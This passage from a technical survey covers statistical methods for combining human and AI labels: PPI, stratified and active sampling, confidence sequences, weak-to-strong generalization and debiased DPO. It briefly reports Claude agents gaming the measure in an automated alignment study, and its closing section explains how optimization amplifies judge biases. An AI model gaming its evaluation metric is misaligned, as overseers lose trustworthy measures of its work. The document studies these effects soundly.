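Researchers in machine translation have long had both human ratings and automatic metrics for the same texts, so they can directly measure how many human ratings a metric saves. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared 25 to 35 metrics on each of six datasets from 2022 to 2024. For every pair of translation systems, they calculated the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores on each passage. The squared correlation between these differences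 is the share of human ratings that the metric saves when comparing the two systems. They then averaged this share over all pairs.

The best metrics were neural networks built to assess translations. The table also includes GEMBA, which prompts an LLM to assess a translation, and BLEU, an old metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation.

| Languages | Best metric | Saved by best metric | Saved by GEMBA | Saved by BLEU |
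|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | not tested | 1.3% |
| English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | not tested | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | not tested | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

Even the largest saving, 18.6%, corresponds to a savings factor of only 1.23. Newer LLM judges may do better, but human ratings of single passages are probably too noisy for any metric to predict the differences very closely.

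To check these figures, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew samples and counted how many human ratings they needed to detect a difference between two systems 80% of the time. Metrics with higher predicted savings did reduce this number more, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across the six datasets.

The metric that ranks systems best may not save the most human ratings. For Japanese-to-English translation, XLsim's average scores correlated at 0.987 with the human averages, the highest of any metric, but it saved only 5.6% of the ratings. Errors on individual passages can cancel out in an average, but the savings from PPI++ depend on how well a metric predicts the human score for each passage.

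The correction is useful even when it saves few human labels. Intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with 20 to 200 human ratings brought coverage close to 95%, with narrower intervals than the human ratings alone gave. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may be too narrow because they didn't use cross-fitting.

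Having people rate both systems on the same passages often saved more work than any metric did. With human ratings alone, using different passages for each system increased the variance by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Doing without the best metric would increase it by only 10% to 23%. The metric helped more only in the English to Chinese dataset.

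## Which items should humans label?

The company drew its 500 conversations at random, so only 58 of its human labels went to flagged conversations, where the judge is usually wrong. The other 442 went to conversations the judge had passed, where it is right 99% of the time. Labelling more of the flagged conversations would make the estimate more precise, but the company would have to correct for the uneven selection.

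The AIPW correction described earlier, (Y − F)/π for each item that people label, works if every item has a known, nonzero chance π of getting a human label. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a conversation (F = 1, Y = 0) that has a 1 in 10 chance of being labeled. The correction is −1/0.1 = −10 if someone labels it and 0 otherwise, so on average it is −1, which cancels the judge's error of +1. The same is true for any judge and any π above zero.

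Weighting can't correct for conversations whose π is zero. If people label only flagged conversations, they could check all 2,320, find the 800 harmful ones and conclude that 4% of traffic is harmful, but they would never see the 200 harmful conversations that the judge passed. Applying plain PPI to a sample of flagged conversations gives an even worse answer. The judge's labels overstate the harm rate in that sample by 65.5 points, and subtracting this from the overall flag rate of 11.6% gives an estimated harm rate of −54%.

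Labelling only doubtful items fails for the same reason: nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The company can send most of its labels to doubtful cases as long as it also labels a small random sample of the confident ones. It also has to know π, the probability that each item is chosen for labelling, which is impossible if reviewers pick whatever looks interesting.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

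The simplest way to vary π is to divide the items into groups before labelling. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) draw a fixed number of items from each group, compute a PPI++ estimate within each, and average the estimates, weighting each by its group's size.

Suppose the company labels a tenth of the flagged conversations (232) and 1.5% of the unflagged ones (265). People would typically find 80 harmful conversations in the first group and 3 in the second. The plain average of these labels is 17%, far above the true rate, but weighting the groups by size gives

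0.116 × 80/232 + 0.884 × 3/265 = 5%.

The margin of error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for PPI++ with 500 labels on randomly chosen items. Matching it with human labels alone would take a random sample of about 1,000, so the savings factor is slightly above 2. This exceeds the earlier limit of 1.9 for this chatbot and judge because that limit applies only when people label a random sample.

The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. For the company, this means 185 flagged and 315 unflagged conversations. The exact split matters little near the optimum, but concentrating too heavily on flagged conversations is worse than ignoring the judge:

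| Flagged conversations labelled | Unflagged conversations labelled | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (as in a random sample) | 442 | 1.7 points |
| 185 | 315 | 1.3 points |
| 232 | 265 | 1.3 points |
| 450 | 50 | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 0 | No valid estimate |

Rare misses remain a problem even with a good split. Each harmful conversation among the 265 labelled unflagged ones represents 67 conversations, so one more or one fewer moves the estimate by a third of a percentage point. About 1 such sample in 20 would contain no harmful conversations. The estimate would then be about 4%, and the usual formula would give a margin of only 0.7 points, so the interval would miss the true rate. The company could reduce this risk by labelling more unflagged conversations or by using an interval designed for small counts.

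In this example the judge gives every conversation in a group the same label, so λ has no effect. It matters when the groups are kinds of task. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a judge that can reliably check an answer about the capital of France but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Their method can use a high λ for the first kind of question and a low one for the second. They prove that, when estimating averages from large samples, the method's variance is never higher than that of PPI++, even without tuning λ or the sample size for each group.

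### Giving every item its own chance

*Active inference*, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024, sets π, the probability that a human labels an item, separately for each item. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of (expected squared error of the AI label)/π. For a fixed budget, that average is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If the judge has a 16% chance of being wrong about one conversation and a 4% chance for another, the first should be twice as likely to get a human label.

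Nobody knows these error rates in advance. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, estimate them from the model's stated confidence. Their method, *confidence-driven inference*, works as follows:

1. An LLM labels every text. A second prompt asks for the probability that its answer is correct.
2. People label some of the texts. From these, a small model learns how the LLM's squared error depends on its stated confidence.
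3. The researchers set π for the next texts in proportion to the square root of the predicted error. They retrain the small model after every 50 or 100 texts or so.
4. They combine all the labels using the 1/π correction, with a weight λ on the AI labels as in PPI++.

The method reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each of three tasks: rating the politeness of online requests, the stance of headlines on global warming and the political bias of news articles. In all three, the LLM was right more often when it stated higher confidence.

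If the LLM's stated confidence is misleading, the estimate remains valid in large samples but becomes less precise. Gligorić and colleagues promise that the result will be no less accurate than human labels alone, but they compare it with human labels chosen using the same π, which can be less precise than a random sample. The company's split of 450 and 50 is an example of this loss of precision, and a team could choose such a split if its LLM is confident about everything it passes.

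A judge's uncertainty is not always a good guide to which items humans should label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu et al., 2026) shows that π, the probability of requesting a human label for an item, should be proportional to the standard deviation of that label given what is already known about the item. The paper compares several ways of setting π in a simulation with three judges, keeping the rest of the method the same. Learning the standard deviation from earlier human labels needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random selection. Setting π by the judges' average uncertainty did about as well as random selection, and setting it by their disagreement did markedly worse.

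The benefit of active selection also depends on how concentrated the difficult items are. In the same simulated data, a fifth of the items had much less predictable labels than the others. With about 2,000 human labels, active inference produced intervals 0.036 wide, compared with 0.037 for PPI with random selection. With about 500 labels, both were 0.074 wide. The company gains more because most of its harmful conversations are among the 11.6% that the judge flagged.

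### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

A team might label a batch of conversations every day and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough or excludes some target value. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If the team checks the interval every day, there are many chances for it to miss the true value, and stopping on a day when the result looks good makes the team more likely to report an interval that misses.

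A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each item, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes. Gao, Hu and colleagues construct one by imagining a gambler for each possible value of θ. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value as each item arrives. If the value is correct, the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the value is wrong, the gambler tends to win. The interval contains every value whose gambler has not yet reached $20.

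The 1/π correction prevents bias from items' unequal chances of being selected for human labeling. The method can use earlier labels to set π for the next item, but it must fix π before seeing that item's label. It starts by selecting items at random until it has at least 30 human labels, and it keeps π at or above a set minimum.

The researchers used this method to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Three cheaper models also judged every pair of responses. The true agreement rate was about 62%. To get an interval 10 percentage points wide, the method needed about 870 human labels on average, while the best competing method that allows early stopping needed about 1,100. Coverage stayed above 95% throughout, including in simulations where the judges shared a bias or all failed on the same 8% of items.

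Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. At an agreement rate of 62%, a team that chose its sample size in advance could get an equally wide interval from about 360 random human labels, without any AI labels. A confidence sequence therefore makes sense mainly when a team needs to keep checking the results. It also assumes that the traffic does not change, so it would not by itself make a monitoring estimate valid over months in which users' behaviour shifts.

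### Building a dataset with few errors

PPI can correct the company's estimate of harm, but it leaves the judge's 1,520 false alarms in the logs. To use the individual labels, for example to train a classifier, the company would want a dataset in which few labels are wrong.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, propose a method that keeps the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit ε, with a chosen probability such as 95%:

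1. An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a small random sample, in which each item again has a known π.
3. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the researchers use this sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of the dataset that would be wrong if they kept the AI labels up to that threshold.
4. They find the lowest threshold at which the bound exceeds ε. Experts label everything at or above it, and the AI labels below it stay.

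In step 4, experts label only the doubtful items. Simply averaging their labels would give a biased estimate of a rate. Selecting items this way is legitimate here because the goal is to correct labels, and step 2 has already used a random sample to measure how many confident labels are wrong. Good uncertainty scores reduce the number of expert labels needed, but the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor.

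The researchers set ε at 5% and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and an older vision model, ResNet-152, labelled the ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the error rate that 95% of the repetitions did not exceed.

| Task | Wrong labels with AI only | Expert labels saved | Wrong labels with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
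| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

The number of expert labels saved depends heavily on how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors. GPT-4o made more mistakes about global warming than about misinformation, but the method saved more labels on global warming. A fixed rule, such as sending experts everything with an uncertainty of at least 10%, is unreliable. This rule saved 62.5% of the expert labels on global warming but left 10.1% of the labels wrong.

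A limit on total errors can be misleading when one category is rare. If experts checked all of the company's 2,320 flags, the only errors left would be the judge's 200 misses, and 99% of the labels would be right. But a fifth of the harmful conversations would still be labeled harmless. Candès and colleagues allow other measures of error, so the company could count a miss more heavily than a false alarm.

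### Routing items to people or models

When several models are available, a *router* can choose which one labels each item. For the news articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between them, which saved 42%. They trained it to reduce the number of expert labels rather than to pick the more accurate model, because a model that is always right would still save nothing if its uncertainty score were always high. They trained new uncertainty scores along with the router, so the improvement doesn't come from routing alone. Training the router requires a small set of expert-labeled items.

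*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) routes preference pairs to people or to a language model. It trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different combinations of human and AI labels, then chooses the combination with the best predicted performance. The resulting mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by contrast, simply pooling the two kinds of label brought no benefit. The router optimizes for the reward model's performance, which could improve even if some labels are wrong. Unlike the method for datasets above, it does not guarantee a limit on the share of wrong labels.

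### Full labels or quick comparisons?

Some kinds of human label also cost more than others. A content moderator might investigate a post thoroughly and give it an exact risk score, or glance at two models' scores and say which looks more accurate. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a budget between the two.

In the simplest version, where the chance of each kind of judgment is the same for every item, comparisons are worth buying if

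price of a full label / price of a comparison > information from a full label / information from a comparison.

Information here means how much a judgment adds to what we already know about θ from the AI scores. If a comparison adds a quarter as much information as a full label, some comparisons are worth buying whenever a full label costs more than four times as much as a comparison. In a more elaborate version, we also choose which kind of judgment each item should get.

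Comparisons generally cannot replace full labels entirely. If two models rate a post's risk at 2 and 4 out of 10 and the moderator says 4 is closer, the true score could be 4 or 9. Dong and colleagues prove that, unless comparisons contain all the relevant information in the full labels, the variance grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero.

The test used about 5,500 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with scores from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. For the same budget, the method gave shorter intervals than buying only full labels, and coverage stayed close to the intended 90%. However, the comparisons were computed from the human ratings instead of being made by people, so every comparison was consistent with the full label. Real moderators making quick judgments would sometimes choose the wrong score, which would make the comparisons less useful.

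### When informative pairs expose a judge's bias

Developers who train reward models often try to choose the most informative preference pairs. If an LLM judge labels those pairs, selecting them this way can introduce bias even when the judge looked unbiased beforehand.

For example, suppose a judge overstates people's preference for the longer response by 10 percentage points in conversations about essays and understates it by 10 points in conversations about code. These errors cancel in calibration data with equal numbers of each. But if a selection algorithm scores the essay conversations as more informative and makes them 80% of the training pairs, the judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average, and the reward model may learn to reward length.

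Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, try to prevent this with a method called *Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design* (NAOD). The "nuisance" is the judge's deviation from human preferences, which the developer has to estimate but doesn't care about for its own sake. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the probability that the judge prefers the first response is

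σ(difference in human reward + judge's deviation).

On some pairs, a change in human preferences and a change in the judge's deviation would have almost the same effect on the judge's labels. These pairs look informative but reveal little about what people want. A small sample of human labels helps to separate human preferences from the judge's deviation. NAOD subtracts the overlap between their effects when it calculates how informative a set of pairs is, and gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change how the trained model behaves.

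The researchers tested NAOD on archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges. They tried 15 budgets, ranging from 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and split the data in 15 different ways. Their main measure was *proxy policy regret*. A policy is a rule for how likely a model is to give each response, and regret is the loss from using the policy derived from the learned reward instead of the best policy. The measure is a proxy because nobody knows people's true reward function, so the researchers substituted a reward model fitted to a separate set of human labels. They calculated the policies from a formula instead of training chatbots and asking people to rate them.

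| How the method chose pairs | Proxy policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Standard measure of information (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same as NAOD, but ignoring the overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced proxy regret by 29.1% compared with the otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap, and it did better in 14 of the 15 splits. But the large improvement appeared only on the proxy. NAOD predicted human choices only 0.06 points more accurately, and its advantage over random selection on that measure was not statistically significant. The judges were also fairly old open-weight models. NAOD helped most with weak ones such as Meta-Llama-3-8B and made essentially no difference with Llama 3 70B Instruct, so the benefit may be smaller with current judges.

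NAOD also needs plenty of earlier data to learn how the judge deviates from people. In this test it had 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge, which Du and colleagues did not count towards the budgets of at most 512 human labels. In a simulation, NAOD did worse than the method that ignored the overlap when there were a quarter as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, about the same when there were equally many, and better when there were twice as many. A developer starting with a new judge and few human labels might therefore do better with the simpler method.

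## How can a model be trained on mixed labels?

Label errors can harm a trained model less than they harm an estimate, or much more. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 90% of the time, and an AI labeller copies their choices but flips 30% of them at random. Its labels favour the first response 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. This underestimates people's preference by 24 points, and collecting more labels would not correct it. But a reward model trained on these labels would still score the first response higher, although under the Bradley-Terry formula the flips shrink the gap between the two rewards from 2.2 to 0.7.

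If the labeller picks the longer response whenever it can't tell which is better, a reward model can predict these errors from length. It therefore learns to reward length, and extra labels only make it fit the bias more closely.

The same distinction applies in reinforcement learning when the reward comes from a *verifier*, an automatic check or a judge that accepts or rejects responses. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong responses by the same factor as the gap between two models' scores, sensitivity + specificity − 1. As long as that factor is positive, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

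In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the maths questions used to train Qwen2.5-7B, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

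This tolerance is unreliable. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts slower learning at worst. The two kinds of error also aren't equally harmful. Another group trained models to write code using rewards whose sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

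### A few good labels or many cheap ones?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy more labels by accepting worse ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on yes-or-no questions made from standard language benchmarks. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the strong labels were the benchmarks' own answers. They priced a strong label at 1 unit and a weak label at 0.1. For each budget, they trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures, using the weak labels first and then the strong ones.

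Weak labels alone worked best with budgets up to 64 units, a mixture worked best at 256 to 512, and strong labels alone worked best from 1,024. Those thresholds come from an average over five tasks. The table gives results for three tasks:

| Budget | Accuracy with the best mixture | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
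| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At 257 units, weak labels made up 90% of the mixture but only about half of the cost. At 1,025 units, they made up about 4% of the cost, so the developer would lose little by leaving them out.

With a small budget, the model hasn't seen enough examples to learn the task, so ten mediocre examples help more than one good one. With a larger budget, it eventually learns most of what it can from weak labels, and spending more on strong labels then helps more than spending the same amount on weak ones. Training on the strong labels last allows them to correct errors the model has picked up.

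The exact thresholds won't carry over to other projects. Mallen and Belrose trained the weak labeller on 8,000 correct answers, which they didn't count toward the budget. That is reasonable if the weak labeller stands for a cheap judge that already exists, but a developer who had to build one would need to budget for it. The thresholds also depend on the strong model. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, 256 strong labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's existing knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. For today's much stronger models, strong labels alone probably become the best choice at an even lower budget, at least on tasks the models learned about in pretraining. The labels in these experiments mostly showed a model which of its existing abilities to use. Adding two worked examples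 to the prompt partly served the same purpose, and raised accuracy at 65 units from 70% to 75%.

### Can a model outperform its own labeller?

A model trained only on weak labels can end up more accurate than the labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model and called the effect *weak-to-strong generalization*. They were interested in a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

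Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak labeller) / (student trained on true labels − weak labeller).

If the labeller is right 60% of the time and a student trained on its weak labels reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and the 90% it would reach with true labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), GPT-4-level models recovered a substantial fraction of the gap.

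The student can outperform the labeller even though training pushes it to copy the labels, errors included. Random errors are hard to copy, and a capable student can already predict the right answer fairly well, so the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels is often the correct one. Theorists have proposed more specific explanations: the student can represent things that the labeller can't, regularization (a penalty on complexity) stops it from fitting every error, or training ends before it has learned them all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a mathematical model with two regimes. In one, the student beats the labeller only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, so adding more eventually does harm. In the other, a large enough student keeps improving with more labels.

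None of these explanations gives much reason to expect the student to avoid errors that follow a pattern it can learn. Recent work has focused on this problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them rather than by their accuracy, and *Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly lossless generalization from learning when to trust the weak labeller.

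In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The student, Qwen 3 4B, and its labeller, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, were both small. Anthropic also found that the Claude agents gamed the measure in ways the researchers hadn't expected. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished when Anthropic tried it in production. Weak-to-strong training can clearly work, but not reliably enough for a developer to leave trusted labels unused.

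### Subtracting the AI labeller's bias from the training loss

PPI can correct a loss as well as an average. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to the DPO loss to get *debiased DPO*.

For a pair of responses, let m be the reward of the first minus the reward of the second, using DPO's scaled log ratios as the rewards. The DPO loss is −log σ(m) if the label favours the first response and −log σ(−m) if it favours the second. Write ℓ(F) for the loss with the AI label and ℓ(Y) for the loss with the human label. The corrected loss is

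(average of ℓ(F) over the N pairs) − (average of w × [ℓ(F) − ℓ(Y)] over the n trusted pairs).

If the same model wrote all the responses, every weight w is 1. As with PPI, the AI terms then cancel on average, however bad the AI labels are, leaving the loss the developer would have had if humans had labeled all the data.

When the human and AI labels agree, ℓ(F) − ℓ(Y) is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the difference simplifies to m or −m. Suppose m = 1, the AI favours the first response and the person favours the second. Then ℓ(F) is 0.31, ℓ(Y) is 1.31, and subtracting the difference adds 1 to the loss. The developer can reduce this penalty only by training the model towards the person's choice.

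An ordinary DPO loss levels off once the model strongly favours the labelled response, but a correction proportional to m does not. A model flexible enough to memorize the disputed pairs could therefore lower the corrected loss without limit by making the human choice on those pairs ever more likely. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by limiting the model's flexibility. A developer fine-tuning a large language model on a small trusted set would probably need to stop training early.

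The weights w matter when the trusted pairs come from elsewhere, such as an older public dataset. Each weight is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses would write both responses in the trusted pair, divided by the probability that the model that wrote the trusted responses would. If each response were twice as likely under the first model, the pair would count four times. These ratios can become very large for long responses. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on every token in the same direction, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000, and one trusted pair could dominate the correction.

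### What the error bound depends on

Xia and colleagues prove that the trained model's average reward falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

(1/βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)].

The term √(v/N) comes from having a limited number of AI labels. It grows with v, which measures how flexible the model is, because a more flexible model needs more training data.

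In √(vν/n), ν is the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels disagree. Only these pairs contribute to the correction, so the correction adds less noise when there are fewer of them. If ν is 10%, n human labels make this term as small as 10n would if ν were 100%. More AI labels don't reduce this term.

The error in the weights is zero if one model wrote all the responses, or if the developer knows the exact probabilities under both models. Otherwise the developer has to estimate those probabilities, and mistakes do more harm when the AI labels are poor, which is why √ν appears here too.

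Outside the brackets, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When β is small, the penalty is weak, so small differences in estimated reward cause large changes in the model, which magnifies every other source of error. The last quantity, ε, is a lower limit on the weights and on the probability the starting model gives to any response.

That limit makes the bound useless as a number. A language model gives almost any particular paragraph a probability far below one in a trillion, so 1/ε is enormous. The bound is better read as a guide to what reduces the error, but comparing upper limits for two methods doesn't show which has the smaller error. For example, the bound contains √(vν/n) where training on human labels alone would give √(v/n), which seems to imply that a labeller that disagrees with people half the time still helps, but plain PPI with labels that poor does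 worse than human labels alone.

### Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption

Debiased DPO still assumes that every response has a single hidden reward. It therefore can't represent cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can easily arise when annotators have different priorities. When people nearly always agree, the formula also requires very large reward gaps: 6.9 to predict a 99.9% preference, and an infinite gap to predict 100%. DPO may therefore overfit such pairs, and its penalty may have little effect on them.

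Xia and colleagues' second method, *debiased identity preference optimization* (DIPO), avoids hidden rewards. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's responses to the starting model's:

1. For each prompt, the current model writes one response and the starting model writes two.
2. The AI judge gives the probability that the current model's response is better than each of the others. The average of these probabilities is a naive win rate.
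3. On the human-labelled pairs, the developer averages the gap between the AI and human labels. Pairs count more if the current model and the starting model would have been likely to write those responses.
4. The developer subtracts this estimated bias from the naive win rate, and updates the model to raise the result, minus the usual penalty for moving too far.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) had already combined a preference model with a weighted correction in this way. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is right in large samples if either the judge's preference probabilities or the probabilities used in the weights are right. More generally, the two errors multiply, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 contribute about 0.02 to the estimate's error.

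Xia and colleagues also prove that no well-behaved estimator of the win rate can be more precise in large samples. However, the proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, and a developer who needs this method usually has a judge whose bias persists. DIPO also takes a lot of compute, since the model must keep generating new responses during training. As the model moves away from the one that wrote the human-labelled pairs, the weights become more extreme. The algorithm caps them for stability, which brings back some bias when the cap takes effect.

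### How strong is the evidence for the correction?

Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarizing forum posts and answering single questions. For each task they took a full set of true labels, flipped 40% at random to simulate AI labels, and restored the true labels for a random fifth. They then compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixture and on all the true labels. In a further test, a small model supplied the AI labels.

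The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews, and against reference responses for the rest.

| Test | Naive mixture | Debiased DPO | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
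| Dialogue, labels from a small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

These are large improvements, but the label errors were random flips, not the systematic bias that the method is designed to remove. About a third of the labels in the naive mixture were wrong, but because the errors followed no pattern, most labels still favored the right response in every kind of pair. The first three rows therefore show that the correction works on random noise, but not that it would stop a model from learning a bias such as a judge's preference for flattery.

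The fourth row is more informative because Qwen3-1.7B made its own mistakes there, agreeing with the stand-in for the human on only 62% of pairs. The correction still helped, but it closed 60% of the gap instead of 92%. The stand-in was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which also judged the final results. For film reviews, GPT-4o-mini stood in for the human. Only the summary and dialogue tests with flipped labels used labels from people, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. In the tests of DIPO, Qwen3-30B was instead the flawed AI labeller, and yet another model stood in for the human.

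Xia and colleagues also didn't train a model on the trusted fifth alone, so their results don't show whether the AI labels added anything. There is reason to doubt that they did. If people choose the first response half the time, their labels have a variance of 0.25, but the difference between those labels and a copy with 40% flipped has a variance of 0.40. Plain PPI would therefore be less precise than the human labels alone, and even PPI++ would reduce the number of human labels needed by only 4%. Debiased DPO applies the full correction, like plain PPI. Perhaps much of its advantage came from cancelling the effect of the noisy labels that had spoiled the mixture.

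The trusted pairs were also a random sample from the same dataset, so the correct weights were all 1. The tests therefore give no evidence on how well the reweighting works with responses from another model.

The results for DIPO are weaker. On film reviews, it won 87.4% of comparisons, compared with 79.9% without the correction and 96.4% when all the labels were true. On summaries with flipped labels, it won 71.7%, slightly less than the 73.1% won by an older method that uses fewer resources and makes no correction.

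### The same correction for image models

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same corrected loss to train image generators, and its tests fill some of these gaps. The tests used 5,000 pairs of images that people had compared. They kept a quarter of the human labels and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, label the rest. The model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, and the errors were ones it made itself. *DeDPO* also tested training on the human quarter alone. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

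| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, both models did about as well as with four times as many human labels. Simply mixing human and AI labels barely helped, and the results got worse as more AI labels were added. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with human labels held at about 1,200, the score fell from 21.82 to 21.69 as the number of AI-labelled pairs rose from 8,000 to 98,000. With the correction, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 at the sizes Pham and colleagues report.

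CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed with people on only about 50% of pairs, which is no better than chance. For SDXL, the corrected loss with CLIP's labels scored 22.57, the same as human labels alone, as expected if CLIP's labels add no information. But for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it scored 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen's labels. Information in CLIP's labels can't easily explain that score, so some of the gain on this model may come from seeing more images, from a side effect of the loss, or from chance. The differences are small, and on a second dataset simple mixing scored slightly higher than the correction for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

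Pham and colleagues show another way to read the correction, as a change to the labels themselves. Unlabelled pairs keep the AI label. On human-labelled pairs, the target becomes

AI label + ((n + N)/n) × (human label − AI label).

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the factor (n + N)/n is 4. When the AI label is 0 and the human label is 1, the model trains towards a "label" of 4, which makes up for similar AI errors on pairs that nobody checked. Pham and colleagues warn that this fails if the AI labeller learned from the same human labels, because it would then agree with them almost perfectly and leave almost no errors to amplify.

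### Why optimization magnifies label errors

A correction for the judge's errors that is measured on a fixed set of responses covers only the errors that appear in that set. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses. A new response can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common.

This effect can be strong under the penalized objective behind DPO, where an extra reward of b multiplies the odds of a response by e^(b/β) at the optimum. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge add 1 point, and responses with and without it are equally good. With β = 0.1, the odds of the phrase appearing grow by a factor of about 22,000, so 96% of the trained model's responses contain it. An audit of the judge on the original responses would probably have missed this bias because it affected only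 one in 1,000 of them. With β = 0.5, the share would rise only to 0.7%, but the model would also learn much less from the judge's correct scores. Random errors have no such effect because they are equally common across all kinds of response.

The company in the running example would face this problem if it trained its chatbot to avoid the judge's flags. The judge now misses 20% of harmful conversations. Training would remove the kinds of harm the judge detects and leave the kinds it misses, so the judge's sensitivity would fall. The flag rate would drop whether or not the chatbot had become much safer.

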